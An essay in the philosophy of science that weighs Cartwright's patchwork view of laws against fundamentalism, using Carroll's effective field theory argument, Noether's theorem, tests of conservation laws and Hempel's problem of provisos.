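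A failure the next year supports him. When veterinarians in Turin tried the vaccine, vaccinated and unvaccinated sheep both died. Pasteur replied that the veterinarians had infected the sheep with blood from an animal dead for more than a day, so they had received other deadly bacteria as well as anthrax.

Much modern technology fits Latour's description even better. Many cars use Hall sensors to measure wheel speed. These sensors work in mud and rain because the manufacturer has sealed a thin semiconductor, its contacts and often a magnet into a plastic case, which recreates the conditions of Hall's laboratory on a small scale next to each wheel.

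The immunity produced by Pasteur's anthrax vaccine, by contrast, seems to hold outside the laboratory. Someone has to prepare and inject the vaccine properly, but the sheep then go back to ordinary fields, where nobody controls the weather, the grass or the amount of anthrax in the soil. Pasteur's colleague Charles Chamberland reported in 1894 that, among more than three million vaccinated sheep in France, about 1 per cent had died each year, including deaths from the vaccination itself, compared with about 10 per cent from anthrax before. These figures came from veterinarians' reports, without a proper control group, and may overstate the vaccine's benefit. Still, they are hard to explain if immunity depended on laboratory conditions. Pasteur's experiments had given good reason to expect protection in the fields, but finding out how much required counting deaths among sheep kept there.

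## Whether fundamental laws hold where no one can model what happens

Otto Neurath, a philosopher and social scientist of the Vienna Circle, gave the example of a thousand-dollar bill that the wind blows about St Stephen's Square in Vienna. The situation is too messy for anyone to calculate where the bill will land. In *The Dappled World*, Cartwright uses the example to ask whether mechanics governs the bill's path at all.

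Most physicists would say that the basic laws of physics hold everywhere, and that the only obstacle to modelling some situations is that the calculations are too hard. Cartwright calls this view fundamentalism. Her alternative is a patchwork, in which each law holds in its own region and there may be places where no law holds.

The sum is certainly hard. A bill weighs about a gram. A breeze of 5 metres a second pushes on it with about fifteen times its weight if it faces the wind, but with less than a third of its weight if it lies edge-on. So its path depends on which way it faces, which depends in turn on how the wind has already twisted and bent it. The smallest eddies in the square are a few tenths of a millimetre across. A grid fine enough to follow them through a 50-metre cube of air would need more than 10¹⁶ points, and someone would have to measure the wind at every one of them before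 starting. (These estimates use mechanics, so they show how hard the sum would be if mechanics applied. They can't show that it does.)

### Two inferences from one failure

Cartwright's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The evidence for the laws of mechanics comes from situations that physicists have modelled successfully.
2. Those situations are of a few special kinds, and a bill in a gusty square isn't one of them.
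3. Success with some kinds of situation doesn't support a belief about other kinds unless there is a further reason to extend it.
4. So nobody has good reason to believe that mechanics governs the bill.

Fundamentalists reason from the same failure:

1. Even if the laws hold everywhere, most situations are too complicated for anyone to model.
2. So universal laws would lead us to expect that nobody can model the bill.
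3. So the failure to model it is no reason to think that the laws don't reach it.

Cartwright concludes that we lack support for believing that fundamental laws hold where no one can model what happens. Her opponents conclude that a particular argument against this belief doesn't work. Both conclusions could be true. To disagree about the world, each side would have to make a further claim about whether the laws hold there.

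Cartwright does go further, but only by making a bet. She told The Philosophers' Magazine that the issue is "how big an induction you want to make", and that extending the laws beyond the kinds of model that have worked is a leap of faith. In her introduction to the discussion of *The Dappled World*, she writes that, judging from the world as she sees it, "the wiser bet is for the dappled world". She grants that someone who already knew that law governs everything could easily explain why science is so patchy, but says that nobody knows this independently.

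Lipton, in *The Reach of the Law*, doubts that the evidence favours either bet. He points out that "dappled" might mean only that there are few exceptionless regularities among observable events, which almost everyone accepts. It might also mean that different laws hold in different regions, which is compatible with everything being governed by some law. Fundamentalism conflicts only with what he calls anomalous dappling, the claim that capacities are everywhere but in some places don't combine in any lawlike way. Cartwright doesn't deny that gravity pulls on the bill in the square as it does anywhere else, but she doubts that there is always a rule for what gravity and the wind do together.

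Lipton tests the argument from failure by asking whether the evidence would have been different if the conclusion were false. People believe a friend who complains of a headache because she wouldn't have complained without one. Would physicists have had more success with their models if the world had no lawless regions? Lipton says he has no idea. In terms of probability, a failure F changes the odds of a patchwork against universal laws by the factor

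P(F given a patchwork) / P(F given universal laws)

For the bill this is about 1, because nobody would manage to model it in either case. He treats the successes of physics, the fundamentalist's favourite evidence, in the same way, because the regions that physicists have modelled might have been orderly even in a dappled world.

This seems right about the banknote, but some failures are much more informative. If laws are universal, physicists should expect to predict the behavior of a simple, well-shielded and well-described system, so a failure there counts against the laws they used. Newton's law of gravitation failed to account fully for Mercury's orbit, and it turned out to be slightly wrong. Cartwright's case would be far stronger if she could point to a simple system that keeps behaving erratically however carefully physicists describe it. A banknote in the wind is a very poor example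 because everyone expects attempts to predict its path to fail.

In her reply to Lipton, Cartwright gives an argument that doesn't rely on counting failures. She says that "force" is an abstract term, which physicists can apply only where one of a few concrete descriptions fits. A body a distance r from another mass is subject to one force, a charge a distance r from another charge is subject to another, and so on. A theory therefore covers only the situations that its descriptions fit. She accepts that forces add as vectors, but she doubts that everything that makes a body move is a force, so perhaps the wind moves the bill in some other way.

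The wind is also an awkward case for this argument. If someone fixes a bill to a balance in a wind tunnel, the balance registers a force. Cartwright could answer that a wind tunnel is another nomological machine and that we can learn little from it about the square. But an experimenter can gradually make the air in the tunnel gustier, and Cartwright would have to suppose that at some point the wind stops exerting a force and starts moving things by other means. That is possible, but nothing about wind tunnels suggests it.

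Lipton also objects that complexity, as an argument for lawless regions, would apply to laboratories too, since none completely excludes gravity, dust and friction. If a mixture of causes were enough to make the laws fail, the world would be chaotic everywhere instead of dappled. Cartwright replies that where there are rules for combining capacities, those rules remain approximately true under small disturbances. She takes this to be a fact about the world that needs no further law behind it. This is a fair answer, but it leaves the boundary of where the laws hold very blurred.

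In the end Cartwright agrees with nearly everything Lipton says. The evidence is not compelling either way, she writes, and she sometimes overstates the case for dappling because the idea delights her and because so many people regard fundamentalism as the only reasonable view. (The philosophers Carl Hoefer and Lawrence Sklar have also defended fundamentalism against her.)

### Carroll's argument

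Cartwright's third premise allows us to extend the laws if we have a further reason to do so. Past progress is a weak reason. Physics covers far more than it did in 1700, but she points out that Newton's followers expected his mechanics to explain electricity and medicine, and that physicists had to invent a new theory for electricity. The physicist Sean Carroll offers a better reason, based on the structure of modern physics.

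Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, argues that, at one level of description, physicists completely know the laws underlying everyday life. "Supervenes" here means that nothing in the everyday world could differ without some difference in the underlying fields. These laws make up the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. He excludes black holes, the early universe and dark matter, and he doesn't claim that the Core Theory helps anyone understand psychology or economics.

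Newton's law of gravitation came with no indication of where it would fail. It could have failed where gravity is very strong, as it does, but also where gravity is very weak, or for fast bodies, or for antimatter. Carroll argues that a theory like the Core Theory is different because it is an effective field theory, which specifies its own limits. It describes what happens at energies below some cutoff Λ and makes no assumption about what happens above it. For a single simple field φ, the potential energy has the form

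V = ½m²φ² + c₃Λφ³ + c₄φ⁴ + (c₅/Λ)φ⁵ + (c₆/Λ²)φ⁶ + …

where m is the field's mass and the c's are plain numbers, which physicists expect to be neither huge nor tiny. The series never ends, so it might seem that an unknown term could always spoil a prediction. But in an interaction at energy E, each extra power of Λ in the denominator makes a term's effect smaller by a factor of about E/Λ. Far below the cutoff, only the first few terms matter, and those are the ones that physicists have measured.

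Experiments at accelerators such as the Large Hadron Collider have tested the Core Theory up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts per particle. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt.) Everyday energies are much lower:

| | Energy in electronvolts |
|---|---|
| Motion of one proton in a speeding bullet | 0.01 |
| Bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 |
| Binding of the electron in a hydrogen atom | 13.6 |
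| Fusion of deuterium and tritium | 1.8 × 10⁷ |
| Carroll's generous limit for everyday life | 10⁹ |
| Tested range of the Core Theory | 10¹¹ |

For chemistry, E/Λ is about one part in ten billion. Carroll's everyday limit is slightly too low, since muons from cosmic rays constantly pass through everyone and average about 4 × 10⁹ electronvolts at sea level. But that energy is still well inside the tested range.

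The Core Theory could also be incomplete because it leaves out a particle. Suppose that an unknown particle X noticeably affects ordinary matter by interacting with electrons. Crossing symmetry, a property of quantum field theory, implies that colliding an electron with its antiparticle can then produce an X and an anti-X. The detectors might not see X directly, but it would give other particles an extra way to decay and so shorten their lives. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, measured the decay of the Z boson and expressed the result as a number of neutrino types, 2.9840 ± 0.0082. Three types are known. This rules out an unknown particle lighter than half the Z's mass, about 4 × 10¹⁰ electronvolts, that interacts with matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact too weakly to matter in everyday life. Vast numbers of them pass through a person in a lifetime,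 and Carroll estimates that about one interacts with an atom on the way.

Accelerators could have missed a much heavier particle, but such particles can't be common. If they outweighed the dark matter, astronomers would have noticed their gravity. For particles of 10¹¹ electronvolts, that means at most about three per litre of space, whereas a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules.

Finally, there might be an unknown force, too weak to detect between single particles but noticeable between large objects, as gravity is. Experimenters have looked for one by measuring the forces between objects of different chemical composition. Any such force with a range above a tenth of a millimetre must be weaker than gravity, and above a millimetre it must be less than a thousandth as strong. Gravity between two people a metre apart is only about the weight of a small grain of sand. The limits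 are looser at shorter ranges. A force with a range of a thousandth of a millimetre could be a billion times stronger than gravity, but it would still be 10²⁷ times weaker than electromagnetism, and stray electric forces would swamp it.

### What the argument assumes

Carroll explicitly assumes quantum mechanics, relativity, and a kind of locality on which widely separated events don't affect each other's probabilities. The physicist Steven Weinberg argued that any theory with these features that also describes particles at low energies will look like a quantum field theory at those energies. He called this a "folk theorem" because nobody has proved it rigorously. Carroll also assumes that the world is entirely physical, and he grants that he has offered good reasons rather than a proof.

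The most important assumption here is locality, which implies that the field around an object is just the net result of the fields of its particles. Carroll admits that this could be false. There could be a force that electrons, protons and neutrons produce when they make up a human brain but not when they make up a cantaloupe. As far as he knows, nobody has investigated this carefully, and he sees little motivation to do so.

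Accelerators test what a few particles do when they collide. Applying the results to a banknote requires assuming that particles follow the same rules in large and complicated arrangements, which is very close to what Cartwright doubts. So Carroll's argument doesn't refute the patchwork view outright, but it makes the view much harder to defend. It is no longer enough to say that physicists haven't modelled the square. A defender of lawless regions has to suppose that well-tested particles, at energies far inside the tested range, stop obeying well-tested equations because of how they are arranged. Nobody has found an arrangement that has this effect, although chemists and engineers work with an enormous variety of them.

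Adlam (2024), in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, questions a different assumption, held by nearly all physicists, that what happens at large scales depends entirely on what happens at smaller ones. She argues that the equations connecting the scales in quantum field theory are reversible except at special points, so they don't by themselves show that small scales determine large ones. She raises the possibility that constraints at larger scales partly determine what happens at smaller ones, but doesn't claim to have established it. Even if she is right, this wouldn't help Cartwright much, because a world where large scales partly determine small ones could still be governed by laws everywhere.

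### The freezing point of water

Whether the laws hold is a separate question from whether anyone can derive something from them. Adlam makes a similar distinction between ontological reductionism, the claim that large-scale events depend entirely on small-scale ones, and methodological reductionism, the claim that the best way to study large-scale events is to derive them from small-scale ones. She notes that the dependence could be complete even if the assumptions needed for a derivation are too complex for any scientist to write down.

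People easily confuse whether a law holds with whether anyone can model what happens under it. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) wrote that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. In the discussion that followed, a defender of the methods he criticized cited Carroll's paper as evidence that physics does have a complete set. Other readers then argued over whether known physics fixes the temperature at which water freezes.

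One reader maintained that the Standard Model does hold in a glass of water and, given unlimited computing power, would yield the right freezing point with no adjustable numbers. Gravity between molecules and the weak nuclear force are far too feeble to matter. The strong nuclear force matters only because it makes the hydrogen and oxygen nuclei. Physicists can calculate a proton's mass from the theory of that force, and although an oxygen nucleus is too complicated to calculate the same way, they have good approximations. That leaves nuclei, electrons and light, which quantum electrodynamics describes. Very different ways of measuring the constant that sets the strength of electromagnetism agree to about one part in a hundred million, and the theory's predictions for helium agree with experiment to about one part in a million. It would be very hard to invent new physics that changed how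 a glass of water behaves without also changing these results.

A sceptical reader replied that nobody has ever made the calculation. Physicists use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and they choose them partly on the basis of experiments on the things they are modelling. A brilliant person who knew quantum field theory but had no experience of ice wouldn't predict the forms ice takes under high pressure. If the Standard Model were slightly wrong about turbulence or freezing, no one would know, because no one knows exactly what it implies about them.

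Chemists do simulate materials from first principles, but they have to use approximations, so the results are hard to interpret. If a simulation gave the wrong freezing point, they could blame the approximations instead of quantum mechanics. If it gave the right one, that wouldn't be very strong evidence for quantum mechanics, because they knew the answer beforehand and might have adjusted their methods until they got it. The defender granted that such adjustment probably happens in many papers, but had a partial reply. For decades the standard method gave semiconductors too small a band gap (the energy needed to free an electron to carry current), and everyone in the field knew it. That error wouldn't have lasted so long if researchers had been adjusting their methods to get the right answers.

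The argument that the fundamental laws fix water's freezing point relies mostly on precise tests of much simpler systems, together with the assumption that many particles follow the same rules as a few. The argument is good, but it gives a chemist almost no help in predicting when a pipe will freeze.

### Local models of a lawful world

For prediction, the dispute about derivation matters much more than the one about universality. Someone who wants to know where the bill will land can't calculate it from the laws, whether they don't hold in the square or hold but can't be used there. She can instead release a hundred bills on similar days and record where they land, without deciding whether fundamentalism is right.

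Lipton makes much the same point about Cartwright's practical advice to build arrangements where the laws can be applied and study everything else by its own methods. A fundamentalist can accept this advice, because he also expects that physicists will never model most of the world. Lipton calls someone who thinks physics should replace psychology "a crazy fundamentalist". A believer in the patchwork can likewise want physicists to keep extending their theories, since nobody thinks they have reached the limit yet. Cartwright agrees here too. She worries that faith in universal laws brings extra money to theories that promise to explain everything, when each project should be judged on its details.

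Whether laws are universal affects how far we should expect predictions to improve with more effort. If laws govern the bill, faster computers and better measurements should steadily improve predictions of its path, at least for the first second or two. If they don't, improvement will stop at some point for no reason that anyone can find. Weather forecasts have improved steadily for decades, which is mild evidence for the fundamentalist.

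But forecasting also shows that a model built on a universal law may fail in conditions where the law still holds. Forecasters start from the equations of fluid motion, which they have good reason to trust. Their computers divide the atmosphere into boxes, often about 10 kilometres wide, and most clouds and gusts are smaller than that. So forecasters add simplified formulas for what happens inside each box, with constants adjusted to match past observations. The equations of motion should hold just as well in a much warmer climate, but a cloud formula tuned to the weather of the past forty years may not.

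## Conservation laws and symmetries as laws without exceptions

Conservation laws are the best candidates for laws that need no ceteris paribus clause, because they concern the total amount of a quantity and hold whatever forces are acting. Nobody can calculate where Neurath's banknote will land, but physicists are confident that any momentum it gains comes from something else, such as the air or the Earth. They are also confident that the electric charge in the square changes only by the amount that flows in or out.

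Conservation laws can be applied without a rule for combining causes. Suppose a 20-tonne railway wagon rolls at 3 metres a second into a stationary 10-tonne wagon and couples to it. Their total momentum stays at 60 tonne-metres per second, so the coupled 30-tonne pair moves off at 2 metres a second. An engineer can work this out without knowing the forces in the coupling. The physicist Richard Feynman wrote that the detailed laws for particular forces all seem to follow "great general principles".

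Scientists can test conservation laws on systems that nobody can model, such as a dog. In 1894 the physiologist Max Rubner reported that the heat given off by dogs in a calorimeter matched, to within about 1 per cent, the energy from the food they had used. Cartwright's complaint that the evidence for physical laws comes only from systems physicists have modelled is therefore much weaker for conservation laws.

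### Noether's theorem

In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that, under suitable conditions, every continuous symmetry of a system's action has a corresponding conserved quantity. The action is a number that physicists can calculate for any path a system might take, and tiny changes to the path it actually takes leave the action almost unchanged. A symmetry is a transformation that doesn't change the action. A continuous symmetry can be made as small as one likes, like a shift but unlike a mirror reflection. If shifting everything in space leaves the action unchanged, momentum is conserved. Likewise, energy is conserved if shifts in time leave the action unchanged, and angular momentum is conserved if rotations do.

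For momentum, the derivation is short. Take two bodies on a line, at positions x₁ and x₂, with potential energy V. Suppose that moving both bodies by the same distance ε makes no difference:

V(x₁ + ε, x₂ + ε) = V(x₁, x₂)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on ε, so the left-hand side can't change with ε either. Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

∂V/∂x₁ + ∂V/∂x₂ = 0

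The force on each body is minus the derivative of V with respect to that body's position, and by Newton's second law this force equals the rate of change of the body's momentum p. Therefore

dp₁/dt + dp₂/dt = 0

and the total momentum stays constant. The same steps work for any number of bodies. V could include gravity, electricity, a spring or a force that nobody has discovered, as long as it depends only on where the bodies are relative to each other. The derivation does assume that the forces come from a potential energy. Friction, as engineers describe it, doesn't, so there the theorem applies only to the underlying molecules.

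### Systems that aren't closed

A falling ball gains momentum. Its potential energy depends on its height above the ground, so moving the ball alone can change that energy. Textbooks therefore usually say that momentum and energy stay constant in a *closed* system, one that exchanges nothing with its surroundings. This looks like an exclusive hedge that is hard to satisfy, because no wall keeps out gravity and every warm object gives off heat. If conservation laws held only for closed systems, they might apply only to the universe as a whole.

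Physicists remove this hedge by stating the laws locally. For any region,

dQ/dt = (flow in) − (flow out)

where Q is the amount of the conserved quantity inside. A kettle that draws 2,000 watts and loses 150 to the kitchen gains 1,850 joules every second. It is nowhere near closed, but the law covers it exactly. A closed system is just the special case in which both flows are zero. The local law is also stronger than the textbook one, since it doesn't let a charge vanish in Vienna while an equal charge appears in Graz. For momentum, a force at the boundary counts as a flow, and so does light. The sunlight that pushed on Gravity Probe B brought its momentum from the sun.

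Physicists can explain any apparent violation of energy conservation by supposing that something crossed the system's boundary unnoticed. A critic could object that this makes the law impossible to refute, but such an explanation can be tested independently, as it was for beta decay, in which a nucleus emits an electron. If nothing else came out, electrons from the same kind of nucleus should all have the same energy, but experimenters found a wide range. Niels Bohr was willing to give up exact energy conservation. Wolfgang Pauli proposed in 1930 that an unseen particle, now called the neutrino, carried off the missing energy. Such a particle would have other effects that physicists could look for, and in 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines reported detecting neutrinos from a reactor.

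### Symmetries that failed

Parity symmetry means that the mirror image of any physical process is also a possible process. Until 1957 most physicists thought it was exact. Then Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues cooled cobalt-60 to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, lined up the spins of its nuclei with a magnetic field, and counted the electrons from beta decay. More electrons came out against the direction of the spin than along it. In the mirror image of this process, more would come out along the spin, which does not happen with cobalt-60, so parity symmetry is not exact.

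Pich and Ramsey-Musolf (2024), in *Tests of Conservation Laws*, describe parity as empirically exact for electromagnetism and the strong nuclear force, while the weak force, which causes beta decay, violates it about as much as possible. Physicists had assumed that parity would hold for the weak force because it held for the forces they had tested, which is the kind of extrapolation Cartwright warns about.

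Many physicists then hoped that a combined symmetry called CP, which exchanges particles with antiparticles as well as left with right, was exact. In 1964 an experiment led by James Cronin and Val Fitch showed that about one in 500 decays of a particle called the long-lived neutral kaon produces two pions. Exact CP symmetry forbids this decay. As Pich and Ramsey-Musolf explain, the weak force would respect CP if there were only one or two families of matter particles, but there are three. CPT symmetry, which also reverses time, must hold in any local quantum field theory that obeys relativity and meets some technical conditions, and nobody has found a violation.

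Parity and CP aren't continuous symmetries, so their failure doesn't directly undermine conservation of energy or momentum. But energy conservation has its own exception in an expanding universe. The universe has expanded about 1,100-fold since the cosmic microwave background was released, stretching the light's wavelength by the same factor. A photon's energy is inversely proportional to its wavelength, so each photon has lost more than 99.9 per cent of its energy, and no other matter or radiation has gained it. This can happen because, by Noether's theorem, energy is conserved only if shifts in time make no difference, and an expanding universe is different at different times.

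Some physicists prefer to say that the energy went into the gravitational field, but general relativity has no agreed way of specifying how much energy the field has at each place. Energy conservation survives as a local law, for regions small enough that the curvature of spacetime hardly matters. This qualification is definite, and physicists can calculate how little it matters on Earth. Even if a ten-metre room expanded with the universe, which it doesn't, light crossing it would lose less than one part in 10²⁵ of its energy. Conservation of electric charge needs no such qualification, because in general relativity its local law holds for regions of any size.

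### Waiting for protons and electrons to decay

The proton is the lightest of the baryons, a class of particles that also includes the neutron. If baryon number (baryons minus antibaryons) never changes, a proton by itself can't decay, because there is no lighter baryon for it to turn into. The electron is the lightest charged particle, so charge conservation rules out its decay in the same way.

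In *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0 and p → μ+π0*, Takenaka, Abe and colleagues (2020) looked for flashes of light from a proton turning into a positron and a neutral pion. They used Super-Kamiokande, a tank of 50,000 tonnes of pure water under a mountain in Japan. Their data were equivalent to watching 450,000 tonnes of water, or about 1.5 × 10³⁵ protons, for a year. If protons decayed in this way after 10³⁴ years on average, about 15 would have decayed during that time. The detector should have recorded several of these decays, but it recorded none.

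Two searches from 2026 also found nothing beyond the expected background. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0* (Abe, Abe and colleagues, 2026) covers decays into a positron and two pions, and *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* (2026) covers decays into a positron and an invisible massless particle.

*A test of electric charge conservation with Borexino* (Agostini, Appel and colleagues, 2015) searched 408 days of data from an underground detector in Italy for electron decay, which would violate charge conservation. If an electron decayed into a neutrino and a photon, the photon would carry half the electron's rest energy, or 256,000 electronvolts, so the team looked for an excess of flashes of the matching brightness. *Test of electric charge conservation in dark matter direct detection experiment* (2025) covers decay into three neutrinos, which would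 leave a gap in a xenon atom and release X-rays as another electron filled it.

Each search sets a lower limit on the average lifetime, at 90 per cent confidence. The limit on proton decay by any route comes from Takahashi (2026), in *Tests of Discrete Space-Time Symmetries*, a compilation by the Particle Data Group.

| Decay | Law it would break | Minimum lifetime in years |
|---|---|---|
| Proton to positron and pion | Baryon number | 2.4 × 10³⁴ |
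| Proton to positron and two pions | Baryon number | 7.2 × 10³³ |
| Proton to positron and invisible particle | Baryon number | 1.7 × 10³³ |
| Proton by any route | Baryon number | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Electron to neutrino and photon | Electric charge | 6.6 × 10²⁸ |
| Electron to three neutrinos | Electric charge | 4.3 × 10²⁷ |

Even if electrons never decay, charge might not be conserved, because the charge on each electron could slowly change. *Lorentz invariance violation and charge (non-)conservation* gives a limit on such a change of less than four parts in 10¹⁶ a year, assuming that the proton's charge changes equally and that the speed of light and Planck's constant don't change.

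Many physicists expect the better-tested law to fail. The best lower limit on the proton's lifetime is more than 300,000 times longer than the best one for the electron, yet many theories that unify the forces predict that protons decay. Super-Kamiokande and earlier experiments have ruled out the simplest of these theories. Agostini and colleagues know of no viable theory in which electrons decay. Expectations for the two laws differ because physicists think the laws have different bases.

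### Constraints and coincidences

Lange (2011), in *Conservation Laws in Scientific Explanations*, distinguishes two ways in which every force might conserve energy. It could be a coincidence, with gravity conserving energy because of its own law and electricity because of a different one, or conservation could be a constraint that any force would have to satisfy. To distinguish them, Lange asks what would have happened if there had been additional kinds of force. Energy would still have been conserved if conservation is a constraint, but might not have been if it is a coincidence.

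His example is a tank of still water. Newton's second law doesn't rule out a force that makes the water start circulating by itself, with some parts sinking as others rise. The changes in the water's gravitational energy would cancel, but its kinetic energy would come from nowhere. If energy conservation is a constraint, it explains why there is no such force. If it is a coincidence, one can only list the forces that exist and note that none of them does this.

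The distinction matters most to someone who meets an unknown interaction. If energy conservation is a constraint, she can rely on it before she knows anything else about the interaction. If it is a coincidence, what she knows about gravity and electricity gives her little reason to expect the same here. (Strictly, Lange's test concerns forces that don't exist. An undiscovered force does exist, so a true law of energy conservation would cover it either way, but she would have much less reason to believe that the law was true.)

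The weak force was once an unknown interaction of this kind. It conserves energy, as Pauli rightly assumed, but it violates parity symmetry. Like parity symmetry, baryon number conservation may turn out to have exceptions. Takhistov (2026), in *Experimental Tests of Baryon and Lepton Number Conservation*, describes it as an accidental symmetry of the Standard Model, one that nobody imposed as a principle. Lange argues that if baryon number conservation is accidental, it doesn't explain why protons are stable. Charge conservation, by contrast, follows from a symmetry on which electromagnetic theory is built.

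Symmetries in space and time are the usual reason for treating energy and momentum conservation as constraints. The physicist Eugene Wigner wrote of such laws that "their validity transcends that of any special theory". But *Are Symmetry Principles Meta Laws* points out that Noether's derivation runs in both directions, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the symmetry explains the conservation law. The theorem also doesn't show that a new force would respect the symmetry.

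In *There sweep great general principles* (2012), Lange leaves it to science to determine whether conservation laws are in fact constraints. Andersen (2018), in *A pragmatist challenge to constraint laws*, replies that experiments alone can't settle this, because the same law can serve as a constraint in one explanation and a coincidence in another. Andersen may be right about explanation, but a physicist facing a new force still has to decide whether to rely on energy conservation. The best evidence for doing so is that energy conservation also held for the weak and strong forces when physicists discovered them, which is encouraging but covers few cases.

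### A car's energy budget

Even exact conservation laws can leave much of a system's motion undetermined. When two smooth billiard balls collide without losing energy, four numbers describe their velocities afterwards, two for each ball. Momentum conservation gives two equations and energy conservation gives one, so the direction in which one ball leaves must be worked out from where the balls touched. With sixteen balls, there are 32 numbers to find, but the conservation laws still give only three equations.

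A car of 1,500 kilograms travelling at 20 metres a second has an energy of motion of

½ × 1,500 × 20² = 300,000 joules

To stop, the car has to shed all 300 kilojoules of its kinetic energy, which can heat the brakes, charge a battery or crumple the bonnet. It also has to pass on its momentum, nearly all of which ends up in the Earth. The conservation laws don't determine where the car stops, or whether it stops at all. The stopping distance is the energy divided by the average force. A dry road might provide 10,000 newtons and stop the car in about 30 metres, while ice that provides only 1,500 newtons would take 200 metres. A concrete wall might stop it in 60 centimetres.

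Conservation laws are attractive as safety bounds because they can rule things out. For example, a car with 100 kilojoules left in its battery can't accelerate from rest to 20 metres a second on a flat road without another source of energy. But whether a moving car can stop before it hits a pedestrian 50 metres ahead depends on how well its tyres grip, which varies with the rubber, the temperature and the rain. Engineers have only ceteris paribus laws for grip.

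## Hempel's provisos: what must be added before a theory predicts anything

Scientists who apply a theory have to add a proviso, the assumption that nothing affects the outcome except the factors they have taken into account. Hempel (1988), in *Provisoes*, argued that the need for provisos undermines a popular view of scientific theories.

### From forces to orbits

One of Hempel's examples is a double star, a pair of stars that orbit each other. Suppose an astronomer knows their masses, positions and velocities today and wants to know where they will be in ten years. She can deduce the gravitational force between them from the law of gravitation without any proviso. To get their accelerations, she then uses Newton's second law, f = ma. But f is the *total* force on a star, and so far she has only the gravitational force from the other star. She has to add the proviso that no other forces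 act on either star at any time during the ten years.

Hempel writes the inference as

(P and S₁ and T) → S₂

where T is Newton's theory, S₁ describes the stars today, S₂ describes them in ten years, and P is the proviso. The theory doesn't include P. It leaves open whether there are also electric forces, friction, pressure from light or, as Hempel adds, "telekinetic, angelic, or diabolic influences". On its own, it yields only a conditional: if the stars start in this state and no other forces act, they will follow these orbits.

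Without a proviso, Newton's laws allow almost any path. A star could travel round a square with rounded corners if some force pushed it round them, and its mass times its acceleration would give the force required. (By the third law, some other body would have to feel an opposite push, but that body could be invisible.)

Whether a proviso is true depends on the facts, whatever evidence is available. If a dark object that nobody could have detected disturbs the orbits, the astronomer's proviso that nothing else affects them is false, even though she may have reasoned well. She can't avoid provisos by predicting only what will probably happen, because the theory of gravitation doesn't specify how often dark objects pass by.

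### What a theory implies about observations

Logical empiricists such as Rudolf Carnap had treated a theory as a way to reason from some observations to others. A scientist starts from a description in terms that people already understand, applies the theory, and arrives at another description of the same kind. Hempel uses the example of a magnet to show why this reasoning isn't purely deductive.

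A physicist sees iron filings clinging to a metal bar and infers that the bar is a magnet. She then infers that if the bar were broken in two, each half would be a magnet, and that the halves would swing into a straight line if they hung close together on long threads. The first inference isn't a deduction, since the bar could be lead with glue on it, but Hempel treats that as a separate problem about induction. The last inference fails if there is a draught or another strong magnetic field in the room. The physicist can exclude a draught in everyday words, but to exclude the field she needs the theory's own term "magnetic field", just as she needs "force" for the double star.

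This is a serious problem for the view that a theory's empirical content is the set of observable statements it implies. If such implications nearly always depend on a proviso in theoretical terms, the set is almost empty, and on this view Newton's theory has hardly any content. The logicians Frank Ramsey and William Craig had each found a way to replace a theory with one that has the same observable consequences but avoids its theoretical terms. Hempel accepts their logic, but their methods can't preserve connections between observations if the original theory doesn't imply those connections.

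Instrumentalists, who regard theories as devices for calculating observations, have a similar difficulty. They have to restrict a theory to cases where no other forces act, so anyone who uses it has to find out whether there are other forces. Hempel thought this favoured realism about the things that theories describe. An instrumentalist could reply that people can use a theory in the kinds of case where it has worked before. That would be enough for routine predictions, but would give little guidance about new kinds of case.

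Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine argued that scientists test hypotheses in groups, so a failed prediction shows only that something in the group is false. They assumed that the whole group implies the prediction. Hempel claims that even a comprehensive set of theoretical principles doesn't imply it, because each proviso concerns a single case and so can't be added to the theory once and for all. Lange (1993), in *Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos*, argues that if "there are no other relevant factors" can be one more assumption in the group, provisos add nothing to Duhem and Quine's problem. He seems right about the logic, since Hempel's formula is an ordinary deduction once it includes the proviso P. But Hempel does identify an unusual member of the group, the claim that the description of the case is complete, which scientists generally can't express in observational terms.

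### A thread, a weight and a magnet

Canfield and Lehrer (1961), in *A Note on Prediction and Deduction*, had raised a related problem. Their example, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the law that a thread breaks if its load exceeds its tensile strength. Suppose the thread can bear 10 newtons and someone hangs a 1.2-kilogram iron weight on it, which weighs almost 12. The thread should break, but it won't if a magnet above pulls the weight up with 3 newtons. Adding "and there is no magnet" to the law doesn't help much, because someone could also be supporting the weight from below.

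To deduce that the thread will break, one needs the further condition that nothing else interferes, and Canfield and Lehrer argued that any attempt to define this condition away leads to an infinite regress. They concluded that if scientific prediction were a matter of deduction, it would be impossible. (Coffa (1968), in *Deductive Predictions*, noted that this argument had gone almost uncontested and questioned whether it was correct.)

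A physicist would probably say that the law mentions the wrong quantity. The thread breaks when the *tension* in it exceeds 10 newtons, and with the magnet in place the tension is only about 9. A law about tension needs no clause about magnets. But to predict anything from it, she has to calculate the tension, which requires assuming that only gravity and the thread pull on the weight. The hedge is now needed to apply the law rather than to state it. The revised law is more accurate, but she will still make a false prediction if she overlooks the magnet.

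### Hedging a law and hedging its application

Lange and his critics disagree about which kind of hedge Hempel had in mind. Lange reads Hempel as posing a dilemma on which many laws are either false or empty. Lange answers that provisos are open-ended but scientists understand them through shared practice. Physicists who predict how far a heated bar will expand don't mention that nobody is hammering on its end, because everyone already believes this. Lange argues that no rule can include everything people need to know to apply it.

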